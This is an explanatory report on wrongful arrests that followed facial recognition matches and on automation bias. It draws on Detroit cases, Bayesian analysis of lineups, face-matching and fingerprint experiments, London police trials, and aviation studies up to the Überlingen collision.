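Michael Oliver's arrest in July 2019 followed the same steps. Someone had snatched a phone, and a detective took a distorted still from a recording. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* says the still showed a dark-skinned man in a red hoodie but did not show his face clearly. The search returned Oliver, a witness picked him from six photographs, and he spent more than two days in jail. The city later settled for $110,000. The same detective was responsible for Robert Williams's arrest and had received the state's warning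 in both cases.

After Woodruff sued in 2023, Detroit's police chief, James White, acknowledged that "it is possible to taint the photo lineup" by including the person who looks most like the suspect. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that he compared this to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup". He defended the software, blamed the detective and said that the lineup had broken department rules because it used the photograph from the search. The court later found that the lineup had used a different photograph, a police picture from 2015. Walker still picked Woodruff, so using a different photograph did not prevent the mistake. Detroit has since banned arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

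### What a witness's pick is worth

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much a lookalike weakens a lineup. Suppose police hold 1,000 lineups, each with a suspect found by a face search, and each suspect has a 0.48 probability of being the culprit. The probability that a witness picks the suspect is 0.6 if the suspect is the culprit, 0.1 if the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and 0.45 if the suspect is an innocent lookalike.

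| Out of 1,000 lineups | Innocent suspects are ordinary | Innocent suspects are lookalikes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suspect is the culprit | 480 | 480 |
| Witness picks the culprit | 288 | 288 |
| Suspect is innocent | 520 | 520 |
| Witness picks the innocent suspect | 52 | 234 |
| Probability that a picked suspect is guilty | 85% | 55% |

In the last row, 288 correct picks out of 340 make 85 percent, and 288 out of 522 make 55 percent.

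By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the lineup, the odds of guilt are 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.92. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the pick if the suspect is guilty divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. With an ordinary suspect, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, which raises the odds to about 5.5. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability of guilt is 5.5 ÷ 6.5, or 85 percent. With a lookalike, the ratio is only 0.6 ÷ 0.45 = 1.33, so the odds rise to about 1.23 and the probability to 55 percent.

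The witness recognises true culprits equally well in both columns and may be equally confident in both. A detective watching the lineup could not tell directly which column the case belonged in.

Laboratory research offers a rough check on the invented numbers. Fitzgerald cites a mistaken identification rate of 50 percent. If half of witnesses picked somebody when the culprit was absent, and spread their picks evenly over six faces, each face would attract about 8 percent of witnesses, close to the 0.1 assumed for an ordinary suspect. To reach 0.45, a lookalike would have to attract nine in ten of the mistaken picks. That is a strong effect, and the true figure could well be lower.

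Adding witnesses helps less than a detective might expect. If five people separately picked the lookalike, each with the same ratio of 1.33, the probability of guilt would reach only about 80 percent, which is lower than after one witness picks an ordinary suspect. Fitzgerald gives a real example from outside face recognition. Thomas Haynesworth was innocent, but a crime victim who saw him in the street identified him as her attacker, and four more victims then picked him from police lineups.

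The prior odds matter too. If only one candidate in ten were the culprit, a pick would raise the probability of guilt to 40 percent for an ordinary suspect and to 13 percent for a lookalike. This is one reason Wells and other eyewitness researchers, whom the ACLU quotes, advise police to have evidence against a suspect before putting that person in a lineup.

Even a weak lineup does some good. In the example, witnesses would not pick 286 of the 520 lookalikes, and police might then drop those 286 as suspects.

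### When officers compare the pictures themselves

An officer who compares the probe image with the suspect's photograph is repeating the reviewer's work, usually with the same two pictures. If poor lighting or a cap makes two different men look alike, the officer can be misled just as the reviewer was. In the Parks case, according to Garvie (2023), the detective's only further step was comparing the suspect's picture with Parks's police photograph. People often make mistakes when they compare unfamiliar faces, even without a machine's suggestion.

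A civilian who never saw the crime is in the same position as the officer. Kovera (2024), in *Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera*, written for the Williams lawsuit, points out that the security consultant in that case was matching faces against a video, not remembering a person. Garvie also describes New York detectives investigating a sock theft who texted the "possible match" to a real eyewitness. They included no fillers (photos of other people), so a witness who guessed could only pick the suspect.

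Some officials still regard an officer's judgement as enough. After the four uncorroborated arrests in Florence, Kentucky, the local prosecutor told the Post that officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods". In November 2026, a federal judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a Florence detective go ahead. Vizcay Osorio says the detective relied on another match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge said the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling, as reported, does not settle whether a lineup would have counted as corroboration.

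### Evidence that does not depend on the face

A lineup held after a face match is not independent evidence, because the match raises an innocent suspect's chance of being picked, from 0.1 to 0.45 in the example.

The same lineup can be an independent check when the lead comes from something other than a face match. Fitzgerald uses the case of Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. The error gave no reason to expect Mayfield's face to resemble the real bomber's, so a witness who had seen the bomber would have been a more useful check than a second examiner looking at the same fingerprint. After a face match, fingerprints are a more useful check than a witness.

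DNA, phone location records, bank records and stolen property in the suspect's home can also test a face match independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that phone records would place a guilty suspect near the scene with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 40, so records that placed the suspect near the scene would raise the probability of guilt from 48 to 97 percent. Records that placed the suspect in another state could clear them just as decisively.

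Some evidence is harder to classify. A matching tattoo is independent evidence if the software and the reviewer considered only the face. If the reviewer chose the candidate partly because of the tattoo, a detective who later notices it learns nothing new. Recognition by someone who knows the suspect is usually better than a stranger's comparison, but it still relies on appearance and can be influenced by pressure. After a face match in Maryland in 2022, a probation officer confirmed the identification of Alonzo Sawyer as the man who had attacked a bus driver. When Sawyer's wife confronted the officer, he withdrew the identification and said that police had pressured him.

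The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance on comparing faces, addresses this problem in its 2026 draft rules. The draft, which Fitzgerald summarises, keeps the usual disclaimer that a result is only an investigative lead, but adds that police should not corroborate a lead solely with an eyewitness identification. Detroit's warning to the detective in Woodruff's case did not include that instruction.

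## Does a machine's suggestion change what people see in a face?

The examiner who picked out Robert Williams and the detective who compared Nijeer Parks's photograph with the suspect's both looked at faces that software had already suggested. The suggestion could have misled them, or they could have found strangers' faces hard to compare. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations by measuring how well people match faces without help and how their answers change when they see a machine's answer.

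### How well people match unfamiliar faces alone

People recognise familiar faces easily but find it hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average person gets 10 to 30 percent of pairs wrong, depending on the test. Guessing would get 50 percent wrong.

How accurately people match faces depends heavily on the photographs. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) compares two widely used tests. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, both photographs of a person come from a single session, with good light and the face turned to the camera. Three hundred untrained people got 89.9 percent of these pairs right. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style photograph with a student ID photograph, taken nearly nine months apart on average.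 Sixty untrained people got 66 percent of these pairs right.

Checking faces at work every day doesn't reliably make people better at it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports that passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers have all performed about as well as untrained people, although one group of German passport officers did better. Professional facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory or eye for faces, are much more accurate than average.

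Police stills are often worse than any of these test photographs. To measure the effect of low resolution, Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of faces. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The researchers shrank the other until only 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils of the eyes, then enlarged it. They also ran a face recognition algorithm on the same pairs.

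| Pixels between the pupils | People's correct answers | People's certainty score | Algorithm's correct answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 66% | 79% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 27% |

The certainty score gives full credit for a "yes" or "no", half for a "probably" and none for "unsure". It measures how firmly people answered, not how likely they were to be right. People answered almost as firmly at 10 pixels, where their accuracy was about chance, as at 30. Accuracy was below 50 percent at 5 pixels, probably because "unsure" answers could not count as correct.

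Merino and colleagues chose difficult pairs of faces, so people would do better on a random selection, but the lookalikes that a face search returns are also hard to tell apart. At resolutions down to 10 pixels, the algorithm was far more accurate than the people, which is a problem for a rule that relies on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

### Pairs that already carry an answer

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann imitated the screen of an officer who supervises automatic passport gates. Their participants judged 210 pairs of faces, 195 of which showed the same person. Each pair had a label beside it that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two of three experiments, 60 percent of the labels were right, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent were "unresolved". Thirty students took part in each experiment, and all knew that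 most labels were right but some were wrong.

The researchers gave each group a different reason to trust or distrust the labels. They told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully before deciding. They also told the last group to check carefully, but this group saw no wrong labels until the final third of the task. At the start, the computer also showed people in this group whether each answer was right.

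| Students' instructions and experience | Fall in accuracy with a wrong label, same-person pairs | Fall in accuracy with a wrong label, different-person pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Check each pair carefully | 18 points | 22 points |
| Check carefully, after a long run without wrong labels | 25 points | 39 points |

Students told to ignore the machine could not fully do so, even though that instruction is stricter than any police label. The instruction to check is closer to what police labels say. Students given that instruction recognised 70 percent of different-person pairs when the label correctly read "different" and 69 percent when it read "unresolved", but only 48 percent when it wrongly read "same". A wrong label therefore lowered accuracy on these pairs far more than a correct one raised it.

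The 39-point fall is less certain than it looks, because each student in that group saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label after the long run of correct ones. The difference between ignoring and checking is also uncertain, because on wrongly labelled pairs the only statistically reliable difference was between the students who ignored the labels and those who had learned to trust them. That reliable difference fits the worry about an officer whose last 20 leads were all good.

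In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the same idea on a much larger and more varied group. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper test of 12 difficult pairs, plus two pairs of celebrities to catch people who weren't paying attention. They excluded the 33 people who got the celebrities wrong. Of the three remaining groups, one saw no suggestions, one saw suggestions they believed came from a computer, and one saw suggestions they believed came from another person. The volunteers could take as long as they liked. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of those who saw suggestions and "different people" for the other half, so the researchers could compare answers to the same photographs under both labels.

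When a pair of faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called it a match 19 percent of the time with no label, 25 percent with a "same" label and 17 percent with a "different" label. The labels also affected answers on pairs that showed one person, which volunteers called a match 72 percent of the time with a "same" label and 66 percent with a "different" one.

To find out how the labels had this effect, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. It uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of same-person pairs that people call a match, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of different-person pairs that they call a match. The function z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

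- Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, is d′ = z(H) − z(F).
- The criterion, a measure of how much resemblance a person requires before declaring a match, is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was 0.05 with "same" labels and 0.27 with "different" labels, a difference too large to put down to chance. The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well under either label, but they required less resemblance to judge two faces a match when the label was "same".

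Howard and colleagues concluded that the label affects people's decisions rather than distracting them from the faces, as Fysh and Bindemann had suspected. This doesn't quite settle whether people see the faces differently. If a "same" label made every pair look slightly more alike, hits and false alarms would both rise and the calculation would give the same result. In either case, an innocent lookalike is at greater risk of being wrongly matched.

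The labels changed volunteers' answers by nearly the same amount whether volunteers were told they came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18 percent) than distrusted a computer's (8 percent). So a police reviewer who knows which candidate a colleague chose may be just as open to influence as one who knows only what the software returned.

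### When people know how accurate the machine is

In the experiments above, many of the labels were wrong, so people had little reason to trust them. Mueller and colleagues used a real face recognition system that made no mistakes on their photographs. They also made mismatches rare, as they are at a passport desk, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In earlier research they describe, people missed about a quarter of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of them when 10 percent were.

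Their 110 participants, all Londoners, judged 160 pairs, including 16 mismatches. They knew that about 10 percent were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. They judged each pair alone and then again with the system's help. Fifty-six participants saw only "match" or "mismatch". The other 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and knew that anything above 0.5 meant a match.

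Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody reached 100 percent, although agreeing with the system every time would have achieved it. People who saw scores changed their answers less when a score was close to 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty, whereas people who saw only a verdict moved towards it by the same amount whether the case was clear or borderline.

The group with verdicts was also more inclined to call a pair a match, and so missed more mismatches. Another 111 people who were told nothing about a machine showed a similar tendency, so the scores seem to have reduced a bias that comes from rarely seeing a mismatch. Because the system made no errors, the experiment can't show whether scores would help people catch them. The participants also had the scale explained to them, but a detective who reads that a match is "93 percent" may not have.

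Carragher and colleagues asked 160 people in the United States to judge 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with help from a simulated system. They had truthfully told the participants that the system was right 95 percent of the time and shown them an example of a pair it got wrong. The participants got 82 percent right alone and 91 percent with help, still below the system's 95 percent.

Before using the system, 130 people said they trusted it and 30 said they didn't. Those who trusted it gained more from it overall. But they also caught fewer of its mistakes, as the researchers found by comparing the pairs on which the system erred with and without its answer on the screen:

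| Correct answers on pairs the system got wrong | Without its answer | With its answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who trusted the system | 78% | 53% |
| People who did not | 79% | 67% |

This comparison needs repeating, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and each person saw only two of the system's errors. Still, it illustrates a difficulty in choosing reviewers, since the attitude that helps people accept good advice also makes them accept bad advice. With the system's help, 15 of the 160 people got every pair right, including those the system got wrong. They were already better than average at matching faces.

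Police officers often have less time than these volunteers had. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own, but without seeing the faces again. They scored 65 percent alone and 79 percent with the system's help, which was still 13 points below the system's own score, even though they knew it was right on 92.3 percent of pairs.

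Participants switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. Each of those 138 switches replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one, and they occurred in 18 percent of the cases where someone faced a system error. People who had been guessing switched to the wrong answer most often, in 33 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent for people who had said they were definitely sure.

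On these numbers, the advice would do more harm than good only if each answer it spoiled mattered about 11 times as much as each one it corrected (1,513 ÷ 138). But that ratio is for a system that is wrong on one pair in 13, and it would be lower for police searches in which the culprit is often missing from the gallery.

Time pressure made people rely more on the system. They gained the most from it when they had only 2 seconds to look, mainly because that was when they did worst without it. Hua and colleagues also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no reliable difference. With only two mistakes at each speed, the study could easily have missed a difference.

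In both experiments, people over-relied and under-relied on the same machine. Someone who agreed with it every time would have scored higher, but would have caught none of its errors.

### Similarity scores and criminal records

A police reviewer usually sees a list of candidates with scores rather than one pair with a verdict. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how such scores affected 149 members of the US public. The researchers took surveillance images of suspects from real cases and searched the internet for people who looked similar. Each participant compared a suspect with three of these lookalikes, believing that a face recognition program had returned them as possible matches. None was the suspect, so the right answer was always "none of them".

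In one task, the three candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers told participants that a higher score meant the program had found a closer resemblance, but assigned the scores at random. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how similar each candidate looked to the suspect, then chose the one they thought had committed the crime, or nobody.

| Randomly assigned score | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who chose a candidate |
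|---:|---:|---:|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People rated the same face as more like the suspect's when it had a higher score, and it may have looked that way to them. The score had no detectable effect on whom they accused. Stewart and Kukucka had predicted both effects, but their experiment is not evidence that a high score makes people pick the wrong person.

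The experiment doesn't rule that out either. With 110 choices, the true share of choices that went to the top score could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 43 percent, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The scores were also all high, and a reviewer might treat 98 and 84 as equally good reasons to accuse someone but react differently to a score of 40. Three in four participants accused an innocent person, but everyone saw scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores contributed to that.

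The claim that machines bias identification decisions therefore has to rest on experiments like those of Fysh and Bindemann and of Howard and colleagues, in which the machine gave people a verdict they could adopt. People who see scores on a candidate list still have to choose, and the one direct test found that they didn't choose by score.

Information about a candidate's past had a stronger effect. In the other task, each candidate came with a random biographical detail. One had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who accused somebody, 51 percent chose the man with similar convictions, 26 percent the man in prison and 23 percent the former coastguard. The convictions raised similarity ratings only slightly, to 3.53, compared with 3.14 for the former coastguard.

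Twenty-two participants accused a man whose prison record showed he was in custody at the time of the crime. Many of them may not have read closely. When the researchers later asked six simple questions about the candidates, 128 of the 149 participants made at least two mistakes. Inattention could also have hidden an effect of the scores. And because the scores were paired with White faces and the biographies with Black faces, the experiment can't show that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score. But police galleries often consist of arrest photographs, and a reviewer who can see why each person is there has the kind of information that misled these participants.

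### Fingerprint examiners and London police officers

Fingerprint examiners also work from computer-ranked lists. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) changed the order of these lists for 23 examiners during their normal casework. Across thousands of lists, the researchers sometimes included the matching print at or near the top or bottom. When examiners wrongly declared a match, they tended to choose a print from the top of the list, sometimes even when the matching print was further down. The position of the matching print affected their decisions most when they spent little time on the comparison.

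The scores of the matching prints did not affect them. That agrees with the result for face scores and suggests that professionals too may respond more to a print's place on the list than to the number beside it. If the same is true of faces, hiding the score while keeping the order would not help much.

Rank can't be the whole explanation in Robert Williams's case. According to Merino and colleagues, the state police used two algorithms, each of which returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired licence photograph was ninth on one list and absent from the other, yet the examiner chose him over the eight faces ranked higher.

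London offers a rare record of officers judging live matches in the street. Between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police tested cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software raised an alert, officers compared the two images and decided whether to stop the person. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, watched six of the ten tests and followed 42 alerts to their outcome:

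| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---:|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers believed the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and the match was right | 8 |

The officers rejected 38 percent of the machine's alerts, so they were not simply obeying it. But of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. Nobody checked who the people in the rejected alerts were. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the officers caught only 16 of 30 known or presumed false alerts. This count excludes the four people they lost.

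Fussey and Murray also describe a "presumption to intervene": officers tended to act on an alert unless they saw a reason not to. A label that calls a match only a lead is supposed to create the opposite presumption. In the officers' defence, they had little time, and a stop let them check the person's identity by other means. An officer might reasonably stop someone on a resemblance too weak to justify an arrest. The stops of the 14 people were still unwarranted, but the identity checks corrected the errors on the spot, which further comparison of the photographs could not have done.

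### How far volunteers resemble detectives

Almost all the face experiments used students or people recruited online, who had no training and nothing to lose by being wrong. Trained examiners are better at the basic task, but their skill is of little use when an image lacks the necessary detail. In one study that Merino and colleagues review, 17 forensic experts were right on 94 to 99 percent of the best surveillance images and only 45 to 54 percent of the worst.

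Accurate experts can still be easy to influence. Stewart and Kukucka cite an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own previous judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one direct comparison between forensic experts and novices, which found that misleading information about a mock crime scene influenced experienced investigators as much as it did students.

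Seeing a suspect's print can affect how an examiner judges the evidence. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether prints were good enough to use. The examiners were more inclined to accept a print when they saw it next to another person's print than when they saw it alone, even if its quality was very poor. A face reviewer who returns to a blurred still after seeing a promising candidate could make the same mistake, though nobody in these studies tested that.

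Untrained volunteers may be the better comparison for many police users. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5 percent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it. Practice can't make up for the lack of training unless officers learn which of their matches were wrong, and an officer who drops a lead may never find out whether the match was correct.

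The differences in the task are harder to allow for. Volunteers judged dozens of pairs in a row and had to answer from the faces alone, while a detective handles one case at a time, can leave the question open and can look for phone records or an alibi. On the other hand, no volunteer had spent months on an unsolved robbery before getting a name from the machine. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to keep investigating or ask for a warrant, the decision that put Williams, Parks and Woodruff in custody.

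## What did aviation learn about pilots who keep the final say?

Airline pilots are much better placed to catch a machine's mistake than the volunteers in the face experiments were. They can check a warning against the instruments in front of them, they have trained for years to read those instruments, and a wrong decision on a real flight can kill them. If pilots over-rely on machines anyway, a lack of means or motive to check can't be the whole explanation.

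### From flying to monitoring

By the late 1980s, computers did much of the routine work of flying an airliner. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) described the pilot as now a manager whose main task was to watch the displays for anything unusual. Because the computers were reliable, there was rarely anything to find. The foundation called this "a classic vigilance task" and linked numerous accidents and near accidents to people's limited ability to do it, particularly when fatigue also played a part.

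*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already explained why such a job is hard. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to notice when the automation fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. People also monitor a machine badly once it has worked acceptably for a long time, a tendency researchers now call automation complacency.

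A traditional way to force operators to pay attention was to make them log the readings. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A supervisor could presumably also sign off a face match without noticing what it shows.

Institutions often install a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

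Checking a computer also takes work. In one study that Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge's main remedy was practice. Skills fade when people don't use them, so the operators of the most reliable systems, who seldom have to step in, may need the most training. A simulator can expose them to rare failures. Making the real computer fail more often would also keep them alert, but she thought this would be a mistake because they would stop trusting it. More than 30 years later, Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) reviewed her argument.

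### A false fire warning

In the 1990s, researchers at NASA and the University of Illinois began to test what people in a cockpit do when the computer is wrong. They called the problem automation bias, a term that others have since applied to clinicians.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights, which went from Los Angeles to San Francisco and used displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that five indicators besides the alerting system could show whether an engine was on fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

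In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had just acted on the message alone, although they agreed that it was only a reason to check further.

A pilot could defend the shutdown by arguing that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a healthy engine, but these pilots rejected that argument in their own answers. The simulator may also have affected them, since their lives were not at risk and a pilot who expects the researchers to stage an emergency may be quick to believe in it.

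Aviation Today reports another study, which compared paper checklists with checklist equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Among pilots with paper checklists, 25 percent shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with the automatic equipment.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on it. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, did double-check the automation more, though this may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. An institution that writes "the human is responsible" into a policy is imposing accountability from outside, as the researchers did without significant effect.

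### Students who knew that the gauges were always right

The pilots' experiment had no comparison group without automation, but an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 included one. Skitka also describes it in *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

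Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers told them that the aid could give faulty information or miss events, but that all the other instruments were 100 percent accurate.

These instructions amount to an advisory-only label, and a better one than the police use. The NYPD's notice warns detectives not to rely on the match alone, but these instructions also told the students which source to believe when two disagreed. The students understood them. All of them later recalled that the gauges were accurate, and 37 of 40 recalled that the aid was not.

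The aid was right about 88 of 100 events. It stayed silent during six others and gave a wrong instruction on the remaining six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of about 6.0 does not appear in Skitka, but it follows from the other numbers in the same column. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce. Students without it missed only 3 percent of the same events, so the gauges were easy enough to read for someone watching them. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Only one of 39 students ignored all six, and nine followed every one.

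The aid still improved the total because it was right so often. Students gained 11.2 correct responses from using it and lost 6.2. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, the gains and losses would cancel out once it was wrong about one event in five. Students with the aid scored 88.7, hardly more than the 88 events it got right by itself, so letting a person overrule it added little.

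The students thought the aid notified them of about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Too much faith in the aid therefore does not explain their errors, and a label that lowers people's opinion of a machine may not stop them from following it.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. But students who often checked the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so the checking may have produced their low opinion of it. Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with feeling that the aid let a student hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

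Unlike pilots, the students had little at stake beyond course credit. They also had to act within 10 seconds, before a gauge returned to normal, whereas a detective usually has days to check a match. Yet the aid did not improve their work with the joystick, which was their main task, even if it let them pay less attention to the gauges.

### An order to verify, a second person and an explanation

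In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways to make people check the aid. Another 144 students flew the simulator. Half of the crews were one person and half were pairs. All of the students knew that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. They gave a third group the same order as the second and also explained how people come to over-rely on automated aids.

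| What the researchers told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---:|
| They could verify | 3.84 |
| They must verify | 3.31 |
| They must verify, with an explanation of over-reliance | 2.59 |

For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction, but it made no detectable difference. This prompt closely resembles a label printed on a face match, because both appear with the output at the moment of decision.

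Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference either, although both students were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also had to do multiplication problems, which imitated a real co-pilot's other duties, and may have had little attention left for monitoring. A parallel study with pairs of professional pilots at NASA also found that automation bias persisted. These findings cast doubt on procedures like the NYPD's, which add colleagues and a supervisor to the review of a match, though police reviewers don't necessarily have another task to do at the same time.

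According to Skitka, the explanation worked and the order to verify did not, but the averages support a weaker conclusion. The group ordered to verify followed an average of 0.53 fewer wrong instructions than the first group, and the group given the explanation followed 0.72 fewer than the group ordered to verify. With about 32 crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the order. Even the students who heard the explanation followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

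None of these measures reduced omission errors, not even the explanation, which covered silent failures. An order to verify the aid's instructions doesn't help when the aid gives none. When Aviation Today asked Skitka what to do, she said there was no quick answer and suggested warning people about these errors during training.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how Airbus and Boeing design their cockpits. It concludes that the interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

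### Not looking, or looking and disregarding

A person who follows a wrong instruction from a computer may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in the first engine, but the gauges show the first engine is normal and the second is failing.

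The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. Most followed whichever source was more reliable and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they acted before checking, not because they trusted a computer over a gauge.

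Choosing an engine on paper is easier than choosing one in flight. Later experiments also complicate her conclusion, suggesting that some people look at the contradictory information but discount it, and others look at it without taking it in.

Still, the students reasoned well when both pieces of evidence were in front of them and badly when they had to look for one. This matters for labels because they leave readers to look for other evidence themselves. In Robert Williams's case, police had a licence plate from related thefts, and the plate had no connection to him, but someone had to think of comparing it with the match.

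### The Überlingen collision

Pilots can also reject correct advice from a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Each had TCAS, a collision avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and can issue a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend.

The controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested. He noticed late that the two aircraft were too close and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators BFU, shows that the Boeing's pilot began to obey within about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but kept descending. In BFU's cockpit transcript, one of them said, "It says 'climb'", and another answered,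 "He is guiding us down". The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing received its advisory, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller rather than the TCAS advisory. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft's flight manual, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance all conflicted with the principle that a crew must follow the advisory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the manufacturer's guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control. BFU found the rules on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". Shortly after the crash, DW reported evidence that both crews had acted as they had been taught.

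Calling the system a back-up is like calling a face match only a lead, because both rank the machine below a human. Here the crew followed the controller, who was wrong. The wording wasn't solely to blame, since the controller's order came first and BFU also criticised how the Swiss service staffed its night shifts. But cautioning people against relying on a machine can be dangerous when the machine's advice is better than the human's.

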